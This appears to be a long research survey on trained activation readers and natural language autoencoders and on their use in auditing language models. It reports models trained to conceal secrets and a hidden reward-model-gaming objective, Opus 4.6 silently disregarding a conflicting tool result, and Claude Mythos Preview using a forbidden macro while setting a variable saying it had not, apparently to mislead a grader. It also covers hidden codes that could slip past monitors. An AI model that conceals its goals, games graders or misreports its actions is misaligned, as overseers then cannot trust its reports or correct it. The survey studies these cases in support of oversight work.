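Nearly all of the improvement comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters, after which scores are too close to the test's maximum to rise much further. The target and the reader also grew together, and a larger target may play its persona more consistently and represent it more clearly, so these figures don't isolate the larger reader's contribution. On a broader set of 500 held-out controls, the reader's loss continued to fall up to 70 billion parameters. It also fell as the training data increased from a quarter of the set to the full set.

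Karvonen and colleagues tested the effect of variety by adding their tasks one at a time. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture scored highest, and in the other two it was within the margin of error. But adding a task also adds examples, so they ran a second comparison on Qwen3-8B to separate the two:

| Training set | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions and classification | 400,000 | Lowest on most tests |
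| All three tasks, cut to the same size | 400,000 | Better on most tests |
| All three tasks in full | 1,000,000 | Best overall |

The middle mixture is 60% text prediction, so it has only 160,000 examples of the other two tasks, compared with 400,000 in the first mixture, yet it does better. This is good evidence that text prediction helps, and that the benefit doesn't come only from having more data. It is weaker evidence that variety helps in general, because the experiment added one task to one model. The same team also tried adding about 45,000 explanations of sparse autoencoder features, which cost roughly $1,000 to generate, but the results were mixed and they left the explanations out.

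The benefit also varies by model. In one test, the target has learned invented facts about fictional people, and the oracle must state them from activations on each person's name alone. On the open-weight models, the full mixture raised accuracy from about 5% with no training to about 14%. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was higher, at 35%, but all the training mixtures scored about the same.

Varied training data also made results less sensitive to the learning rate. A Gemma-2-9B reader trained only on system-prompt questions identified the user's gender, which the target model had learned to conceal, 91% of the time at its best learning rate and 65% at the second best. With the full mixture, results were fairly stable at all but the highest learning rate. This stability matters because an auditor who doesn't know the hidden fact can't check answers against it to tune the learning rate.

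### Changes to the recipe in 2026

In March 2026, Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reported in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that when these oracles were used on new problems, their answers tended to be vague or made up. They thought the cause was probably the training data and methods rather than the approach itself. They suggested training on the target model's reasoning traces instead of general web text, and explicitly training the oracle to express uncertainty.

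Bauer and colleagues followed the first suggestion and made four changes to the recipe, testing each on Qwen3-8B. They measured the results on AObench, a set of tests they built, and adjusted the scores for chance. The original recipe scores 0.244.

Their largest gain came from replacing the training questions. They argue that the answers to Pan and colleagues' questions often can't be easily retrieved from the activations, so training on them teaches the oracle to guess or stay vague. Those questions also concern a prompt that someone else wrote rather than the target's own reasoning. To write new ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a chain of thought that the target produced, cuts it in two, and writes a question about the second part. For example, if the target abandons an approach after half a page, Sonnet might cut the text just before the change and ask what happens next. The oracle receives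 activations only from the first part. Sonnet's instructions call for questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing only the question data raised the score to 0.310.

Sonnet has to infer from the text alone what the activations probably contain, so the new data improves on the old assumption but still depends on it.

The second change replaced web pages with the target's own chains of thought in the text-prediction task. Bauer and colleagues reason that predicting the next words of a web page requires knowing what the page said, which may have little to do with what the model is currently computing. On its own, this change raised the score only to 0.274.

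Bauer and colleagues also changed which layers the oracle receives activations from. The original oracles received them from a single layer at a time, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's depth. A layer at 62% worked better than one near the middle, and layers 21 to 25 together worked better still. Adding layers lengthens the input, which slows training, and one well-chosen layer gives most of the gain. Bauer and colleagues list using more layers, or all of them, as future work.

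Finally, they doubled the strength of the injection. In the toy example above, the added vector becomes (8, 4, 8) and the sum becomes (8, 10, 8). They argue that this helps because language models usually spread attention over many tokens and rarely process a prompt in which one position holds all the important information. The overall gain was small, but a combined score for avoiding false statements rose from 79% to 85%.

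With all four changes, the score reached 0.435, but Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal. They consider the more specific answers and better instruction-following to be the real improvement. The benchmark also somewhat favours their recipe, because they designed the training questions and the tests around the same goals, and both draw heavily on the target's reasoning traces.

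They had less success training the oracle directly to give good answers. They tried two methods that reward or penalise whole answers, with a language model as the judge. One was unstable and often led to repetitive output, while the other improved results on some tests and worsened them on others. The judge could not reliably tell good oracle answers from bad ones, even with written criteria. They also warn that although loss on the text-prediction task falls very regularly with more training, the oracle may only be learning the surface statistics of text.

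Donnelly and colleagues trained their oracle with the original recipe, not the new one. It did no better than chance at detecting evaluation awareness, but we can't tell from their result how an improved oracle would have done.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes its answers from the target model's behaviour instead. The target, Qwen3.6-27B, generates five replies to the same prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 writes questions and answers about what the replies have in common. The correct answer then describes what the model tends to do, whether or not any instruction asked for it. The paper trains the target itself to answer questions in a separate "observer" role, using a mix of this data and questions about hidden traits much like LIT's pirate. The observer sees the whole conversation and computes its own activations, so none need to be inserted. This avoids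 the mismatch between layers, but it also prevents a user from pointing the observer at a single activation and asking what it contains.

### One reader for several target models

LIT and the Activation Oracles train a separate reader for each target model, usually starting from a copy of the target. This takes a lot of compute when the target is large. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single reader that can read activations from several targets, even when those activations differ in length and format.

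It does this with an adapter, a trained network that translates an activation into a series of soft tokens. These are vectors like the token embeddings the reader normally receives, but they need not match any real token. The adapter thus converts a foreign activation into a form the reader's bottom layer can process, which the untrained readers failed to do.

Training has two stages. The first stage uses about 469,000 examples of at most 64 tokens each. The reader's weights stay fixed while the adapter learns to produce soft tokens from which the reader can reconstruct the target's input text. The second stage jointly trains the adapter and a LoRA on the reader, using 950,000 questions and answers about the text. The questions cover details such as the profession of a person mentioned in the text, as well as its general topic. To add another target model, the researchers can freeze the reader's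 LoRA and train only a new adapter.

They compared the answers with reference answers by BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning on which 1 is a perfect match and unrelated text can fall below zero. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Reader model | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, full training | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.379 |
| LIT | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.370 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, full training | Qwen3-4B | 0.369 |
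| Activation Oracle | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.362 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, new adapter only | Qwen3-4B | 0.346 |
| Patchscopes | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.147 |

A reader from another model family, half the size of the target, does about as well as the target reading its own activations. Training only the adapter lowers accuracy slightly in this setup, but not when the target is Qwen3-4B. A smaller reader saves more compute when the target is larger. With a 12-billion-parameter target, one pass through both training stages took 14.3 processor-hours using a 4-billion-parameter reader, compared with 33.6 when the target read its own activations.

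Separating the two models also lets researchers change the size of the reader alone, which was not possible in Pan and colleagues' design. With Llama-3.1-8B as a fixed target, BERTScore was 0.323 for a reader of 0.6 billion parameters, 0.369 at 4 billion, 0.368 at 8 billion and 0.388 at 14 billion. A larger reader therefore helps even when the target stays the same, but the gains past 4 billion parameters are small.

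In the same work, readers generalised only to a limited extent to new kinds of question, and needed a varied training mixture from the start. A reader trained on classification and summaries scored only 0.143 on questions about specific facts. Further training on such questions raised this to 0.366, but lowered its score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. A reader trained on all the tasks together scored 0.361 on facts and still scored 0.314 on the original tasks.

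In another test, the trained reader received the question without the activation. It still did fairly well on classification, where the training data had taught it what answers to expect, but much worse on facts and summaries. The adapter therefore mainly contributes the specific content of each text. It is also the part that must be retrained for each target and layer, and in the default design it has about 241 million parameters, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe on the same activation.

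## Descriptions produced without a question

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained without questions and answers, so unlike a reader trained on them, it doesn't depend on someone's guess about what an activation contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained information about it. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, and judged that its early outputs were plausible but very lossy, and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

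### From activation to text and back

The describing model, or verbalizer, is a copy of the target. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation replaces one of the prompt's token embeddings. The activation comes from a middle-to-late layer but enters before the first layer, which creates the same mismatch that affects Patchscopes. For open-weight models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale the activation to a large length. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can process it. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in total.

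The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives the description inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor has no access to the original text or activation.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

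Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the mean activation over the whole dataset:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers first scale all activations to length 1, so an NLA discards an activation's length, as an Activation Oracle does.

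Suppose a dataset has two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. Suppose also that the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. The squared errors are 0.0016 + 0.0784 = 0.08 and 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Their average is L = 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52.

### The warm start and the two updates

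Training from plain copies of the target was unstable because the layer mismatch made the verbalizer write nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a summarisation task. Claude Opus 4.5 receives a text cut off at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation from the summary. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

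Opus 4.5 is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation, much like the answers used to train LIT. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases. Here the guesses are only a starting point for training, but their style of short paragraphs with bold headings persists through the rest of it.

In the main phase, the two models train together. Each training step updates both models separately, and each update treats the other model as fixed. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the squared error as its reward, because no gradient passes back through its discrete word choices. In the open-weight versions, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3,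 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, and the update makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

The researchers also subtract a penalty when the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that the tuned lens is trained to minimise.

### How much training adds

FVE rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

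Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests to check whether the descriptions also improved. In each test, they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the text. Scores rose during training for all three models, but some gains were small. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%, so the descriptions already contained most of the information needed for this test after the warm start, when FVE was much lower. They suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test is noisy.

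FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different targets. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the targets may explain part of this. A language model given the full input text would probably score high on all five tests, so they measure progress within a training run but can't show that an NLA is better than other tools.

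### Hidden codes

The loss does not require readable text, so gibberish could score just as well if the reconstructor learned to decode it. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE rose. The warm start and the penalty on word probabilities keep the text in English, but its quality still declined steadily over training.

Fluent text could also hide a code. The choice between two synonyms might convey something to the reconstructor that no human reader would notice. Rewording the text should destroy such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. Shortening the description to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as did removing contradictory claims to make it coherent. Both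 changes remove information, so the researchers don't consider these results clear evidence of a code. But the second result suggests that contradictory claims help the reconstructor, even though a human reader can't believe them all.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 60 conversations. The test measures the angle by which rewriting a description turns the reconstruction, as a percentage of the angle between the original reconstruction and one made from a different activation's description. The median paraphrase turns the reconstruction by 2.1%, and shuffling all the words turns it by 15.2%. Denamganaï concludes that any private convention concerns the order of words rather than their choice. But ordinary English also uses word order, so the 15.2% need not reflect anything private.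 It is also low for text that a person could hardly read, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on which words occur.

The averages hide some failures. About 5% of the paraphrases caused a drop of more than 25%, although a judge model had confirmed that their meaning was unchanged, and a reader can't tell which ones they are. The paraphrasing model also shares its pretraining with the NLA, so the test could miss a convention that both learned there.

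### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

The verbalizer could also do well by copying the target's input, which would be a form of text inversion. Descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but they can't reproduce all of it because the training texts are longer than the 500 tokens available.

A harder problem is that false statements can help reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that an accurate reconstruction shows only that a description has enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. In one case, the target model processed a text about Korean historical records, and the NLA's description wrongly stated that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The name of a Korean chronicle may still help the reconstructor produce roughly the right vector.

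Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims and measuring the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, so the reward favours truth to some extent. However, deleting a false claim related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and in Denamganaï's tests the reconstructor could barely distinguish a true description from one with a single claim altered. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the company's researchers read descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

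One such check uses the reconstructor to make a steering vector. Researchers edit a description z into z′, run both through the reconstructor R, and add a multiple of the difference to the target's activation:

v = R(z′) − R(z)

In a toy experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the resulting vector, which produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. They take this as evidence that the description captures a belief that precedes the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector contains the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the state affects the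 choice, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

### Evidence from unprompted mentions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question that mentions what the investigator suspects. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message, its NLA had described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply. An Activation Oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian might have answered yes only because the question made that plausible. The NLA's verbalizer always gets the same prompt, which mentions no hypothesis. Also, probably no one would have thought of the right question to ask.

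The argument can be made precise with likelihood ratios. The rates in this table are invented for illustration:

| Result | Rate if the claim is true | Rate if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers "yes" | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Oracle answers "no" | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Description mentions the claim | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |
| Description does not mention it | 80% | 99.5% | 0.8 |

Each result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by its ratio. If a claim has a 1% chance of being true beforehand, a "yes" from this oracle raises that to 1.8%, and an unprompted mention raises it to 29%. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles confidently invent details when users press them to be specific, which would bring the ratio for "yes" closer to 1.

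The same table shows the advantage of a targeted question. An oracle's "no" divides the odds by five, while an omission from a description hardly changes them. A description has limited space, and the loss favours whatever accounts for the most variance, which may not be what an auditor cares about. An NLA could in principle omit a component as small as Sonnet 4.5's influential J-space component and still reach an FVE of 0.8.

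Unprompted mentions are also weaker evidence when an investigator reads many descriptions and picks out the striking ones. If 0.5% of descriptions contain a false mention and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in fifty descriptions is 22%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust a claim more when it recurs at several nearby tokens, and they found that such claims are more often true. But neighbouring activations have much in common, so they may lead to the same mistake. The Russian case had a better check. Across five transcripts with different language switches, mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

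### Turning a verbalizer into an oracle

If describing activations teaches a general ability to interpret them, a trained verbalizer should also make a good question-answering reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four training checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on Pan and colleagues' questions. They compared these with readers first trained on a simpler task, reproducing between 1 and 50 of the tokens before an activation, which is close to the text-prediction task for Activation Oracles.

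All the NLA-based readers beat a copy of Opus 4.6 that was trained on the questions alone. But more NLA training didn't reliably help, and the version from just after the warm start sometimes did best. The text-prediction readers were often competitive and cost less to train, so the researchers don't recommend the NLA as the practical way to get a good oracle. After two or three million text-prediction examples, however, readers on one test tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

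The wording of the question remained a problem with every starting point, and simple rewordings changed scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test about a request to bypass electronic locks, one reader invented an explanation about users choosing a memorable name. The researchers found errors like this harder to interpret than an NLA's errors, because the reader can base an invented story on the question.

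### Predictive Concept Decoders

An NLA has to express the activation in English. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, at the research lab Transluce, use a short list of concepts in place of the description. An encoder turns the activation h into the list, and a decoder, which is a copy of the target with a LoRA, answers questions from the list alone:

h′ = E · TopK(W · h + b)

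Each of the 32,768 rows of W gives one score for the activation, computed like a linear probe's score before the sigmoid. The encoder is therefore a large bank of scalar probes, except that training finds the directions without labels. At each token, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the matrix E converts the result into a vector that enters the decoder's bottom layer. The choice of 16 concepts out of 32,768 can carry about 196 bits, and the scores add at most 256 more, at 16 bits each. The decoder can write at any length, but for each token it receives less than 1% of the 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits in the full activation.

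The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes 32 tokens, the encoder receives the activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens of the passage. Nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in a run of 72 million tokens, so Huang and colleagues added a loss term that moves the directions of unused concepts towards the current activation. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the target infers about a user.

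On two held-out user attributes, gender and age, the decoder matched a LatentQA reader that received the full activations, once pretraining reached 36 million tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder performed poorly as the encoder. On jailbreaks, the effect of the bottleneck depended on the attack. When the prompt presented the harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for LatentQA and for asking the target model directly. On a more complicated word-game attack, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the top 16 concepts had left out much of the information it needed.

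The encoder never receives the question, so a leading question can't change the list of concepts, although it can still influence the decoder's answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates the steps similarly, with a first stage that writes out an activation's content without reference to any question. With a concept decoder, users can also check an answer against the list. When the decoder was asked which non-numerical concepts the target represented while wrongly judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, about 30% of its answers mentioned dates and times, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. This explanation is credible because earlier research found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

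A second example is less convincing. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request. But when the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept whose description included legal contexts was active. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active for reasons unrelated to liability.

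The descriptions come from a separate automated process that looks for what the texts that most strongly activate a concept have in common. They can be hard to connect to an answer. For example, for one user whom the target took to be male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An NLA might eventually help with this labelling. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave sparse autoencoder features to an NLA's verbalizer and got passable descriptions for some of them. They stress that the test was very informal.

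## Behaviours found without labels fixed in advance

Researchers have used open-ended probes to identify hidden personas, recover secrets, describe what fine-tuning changed in a model, and audit a version of Claude before its release. In most of these cases, nobody had trained a classifier for the property the probe found. This doesn't show that a classic probe would have failed, and several of the published comparisons omit the classic probe that seems most likely to succeed.

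### Hidden personas

Pan and colleagues compared their reader with GPT-4 on the persona test, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the target model. GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including the replies, but not the instruction that set the persona. The 25 characters on the easy list range from Cleopatra to Winnie the Pooh, while the hard list contains only scientists.

The reader beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points on the hard list and by 2.7 on the easy one. Each persona is worth 4 points, so the 2.7-point margin is less than one persona. SelfIE, the untrained reader, was more than 75 points behind on both lists. With Gemma-3-4B as the target, the trained reader's lead over prompting was larger on the easy list (90% to 76%) than on the hard one (80% to 76%). The large gain on scientists may therefore be specific to one model.

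The reader should have some advantage over GPT-4, since the activations can carry information about the persona that isn't in the text. In one conversation, the target was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing equally well. GPT-4 couldn't distinguish between the two using the text alone, while the reader gave more precise information about Shannon.

GPT-4 makes the final choice from the list of 25 characters, so the scored task is closed-set and a linear probe could have competed. To train the probe, researchers would run the target model as each character on other instructions, label the activations by name and fit a 25-way classifier. Unlike that classifier, the reader could presumably describe a character outside the list. A logit lens, which the comparison doesn't include, also needs no list and might have ranked part of the character's name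 highly.

The scoring also allows retries. If GPT-4 chooses the wrong name, the method gets another conversation and GPT-4 chooses again with the extra material. An auditor facing an unknown persona would not have the list, or anyone to tell them that the first answer was wrong.

### Secrets that a model was trained to keep

Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation Oracles in auditing games, in which investigators must uncover a behaviour or secret deliberately trained into a model. The models came from earlier work by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues and keep three sorts of secret:

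- Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each help the user guess a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever stating it.
- Other versions of Gemma-2-9B answer as though the user were a man, or as though the user were a woman, and deny knowing which.
- A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows an extra instruction in its prompt, written in the base64 encoding, and never reveals what it says.

The researchers demanded the secret from the target, which gave a harmless reply. They passed the activations from that demand to the oracle and asked it a direct question, such as what the secret word in the text was. For each task they wrote two questions and kept the one that worked better on validation prompts. The comparison methods were pipelines of one to four steps that Cywiński and colleagues had optimised by hand, with auditing agents using tools such as the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and steering.

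The oracle outperformed the best earlier methods that used the model's internals on all three tasks. It named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. It identified the user's gender correctly 97% of the time. The best earlier methods used the logit lens for the word and the instruction, and sparse autoencoders for gender.

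A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The best one here has the target continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is". This presumably works because the target learned to keep its secret only when speaking as the assistant. The oracles matched or exceeded this method on two of the three tasks, and the black-box method did better on the third.

To find the secret word with a linear probe, someone would have had to suspect "moon" before training the probe. The logit lens needs no such guess because it ranks the whole vocabulary, but it reached only 4%. Since the correct answer is a single word, the oracle's lead here comes from extracting more from the activations, not from being able to write sentences.

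Part of that lead also depends on which tokens' activations the reader receives. A reader trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions found 4.4% of the words when given activations from the whole prompt, about the same as the logit lens. It found 21.6% when given only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. On the other tasks, the full prompt worked better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor without the answers would find it hard to choose which activations to use.

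The gender question allowed only "Male" or "Female" as answers, so it was a scalar question. The oracle's training mixture also included 48,000 examples from a labelled gender dataset. Those labels can't explain most of the result, since a reader trained without them reached 91% at its best learning rate. But the published comparison has no result for the natural baseline, a linear probe fitted to texts about men and women.

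The encoded instruction is several words long, so it is the best test of what full-sentence output adds. A scalar probe would have needed the exact phrase as a candidate. The logit lens still did well because an auditing agent can assemble a phrase from a list of tokens. Writing the phrase out directly scored only 7 points higher. Base64 is a public encoding, so an auditor who has the full prompt could decode the instruction without a probe.

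### What fine-tuning changed

When a model picks up an unwanted behaviour in fine-tuning, an auditor who also has the original model can compare the two. Both models process the same prompt, and the auditor subtracts one activation from the other:

Δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's removes what the two share and leaves the change. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models, three from Qwen3-8B and three from Gemma-2-9B. They trained the models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat to make the change harder to detect. The shared prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle had to say what was happening in the text from the activation differences at the prompt's first ten tokens, although it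 had never been trained on differences.

An agent based on GPT-5 read ten of these answers and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. Another model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5. Oracles averaged about 2, as did the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a specialised method by Julian Minder and colleagues that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. Both scored slightly higher than an agent that could only talk to the models. ADL requires about 100 trial runs per task to set the steering strength, whereas the oracles needed no tuning.

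A grade of 2 means the agent identified the rough topic, such as finance, without noticing that anything was wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues argue that there was little more to find in these models, because only one of the six misbehaved noticeably outside its topic. However, all six still misbehaved within their topics, and a grade of 3 requires the right topic plus a hint that something is wrong. A safety auditor would want at least that hint.

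In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied released NLAs for four open-weight models to the same problem. An NLA learns only from whole activations, so they first tested whether its descriptions respect addition and subtraction. They used word analogies, for example

h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

and checked whether the description of the result mentioned "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80 to 87% of descriptions contained the target word and almost none contained the subtracted one. The activation for "woman" might bring up "queen" without any arithmetic. But the rate was still 77 to 82% for analogies in which descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target.

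They then studied secret-word models like those above, 20 for each of the four original models, using neutral prompts that had nothing to do with secrets. Descriptions of the differences named the secret word for most of the models. Tokens before the user's message, such as those that open the system prompt, gave the best results. Activations at those tokens don't depend on what the user writes next, so an auditor doesn't have to design a revealing prompt or have the fine-tuned model generate any text.

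Each of these successes required only one mention across four descriptions of the same vector, and a word found at one position was often missing at the next. "Book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" also appeared in descriptions for models with quite different secrets. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the descriptions with those for other fine-tuned models before treating a word as evidence of a model's secret.

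Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the secrets of six training models, improved the verbalizer's descriptions of seven other models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of descriptions that named the right secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%. With Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. This step uses labels, but for different words than the ones the verbalizer has to find.

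The same work repeated the audit of harmful fine-tuning on versions of Qwen2.5-7B. A black-box agent could put five prompts to the models, while the agents with the other tools could put none:

| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation Oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
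| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The grades are higher than in the earlier study, probably because the chat data added in that study had weakened the change. ADL has the highest average grade, so the two trained readers have no overall advantage over a method that requires no training and includes a single-token readout. The NLA does less well because its descriptions tend to open with a label for genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and the agent mistook this recurring label for the main finding and overlooked the financial advice. Linear topic probes applied to Δh might also have identified finance, medicine and sport, if someone had thought to include those topics.

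### Replies in the wrong language, and other audit findings

In one transcript, an early Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA descriptions contained references to Russian before any plausible cue in the message. The first obvious cue was the word "vodka", but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

The researchers suspected faulty training data because the model inferred the user's native language so firmly from so little evidence. They guessed that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. Training on these examples would teach a model to detect traces of the user's native language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

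The Russian reply is the clearest case here of a probe leading researchers to the cause of a behaviour, but a classic tool could well have done the same. "Russian" is a single word that a logit lens can rank, linear probes can easily learn to identify languages, and Russian is an obvious thing to look for after a reply in that language. The descriptions added that the representation concerned the user rather than the language of the text. Someone could build a probe for that too, but only if they already had the idea.

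Another finding from the same audit is harder to express as a score. A user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491, and the researchers rigged the calculation tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict. The researchers concluded from the NLA descriptions that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

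The researchers checked part of this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual sparse autoencoder features contribute to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more strongly to the earlier answer than to the tool's result. A deception probe might also have given a high score at the final token, and an investigator with only that score could easily have taken it as evidence of a plan to deceive.

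In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was told not to use macros. It used one and set a variable stating that it hadn't. The natural-language descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead that grader, though the model's output did neither. A classic approach would have needed at least two probes, one for thoughts about grading and one for deception, and some way to connect them.

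### An auditing game with a hidden motive

These audit findings are single cases that researchers noticed and then investigated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. This version does whatever it predicts would get a high score from a reward model, which is a model that scores replies during training.

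The model acquired its beliefs from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These include biases toward chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits were documented biases of reward models, not just list odd habits.

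Agents with an NLA managed this without access to training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for something that brought out a habit, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias. The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the training data, but it did not significantly increase the number of individual habits they found. Agents could find those by talking to the model, and the descriptions mainly helped them see what the habits had in common.

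The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any setting. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. But in earlier work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents themselves. So a dictionary of scalar features can be enough if its training data contains the concept, but an auditor can't assume that it does.

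Plain text search was the strongest alternative. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often looked for "reward model" and found the fictitious paper almost immediately. Adding an NLA did not help them. They did better than agents with all the training data, which mostly searched the later training stages because they expected the problem to come from there.

The comparison between the NLA and the sparse autoencoder isn't quite even. Both were trained on the same generic text, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive Haiku, so its weights already contained the fictitious paper. Some of its descriptions named the Oxford study outright, and it might do so even when the activation offers little evidence of the study. The researchers view this as NLA training bringing out knowledge the model has but hides. That may be just as useful to an auditor, but it is weaker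 evidence about any particular activation.

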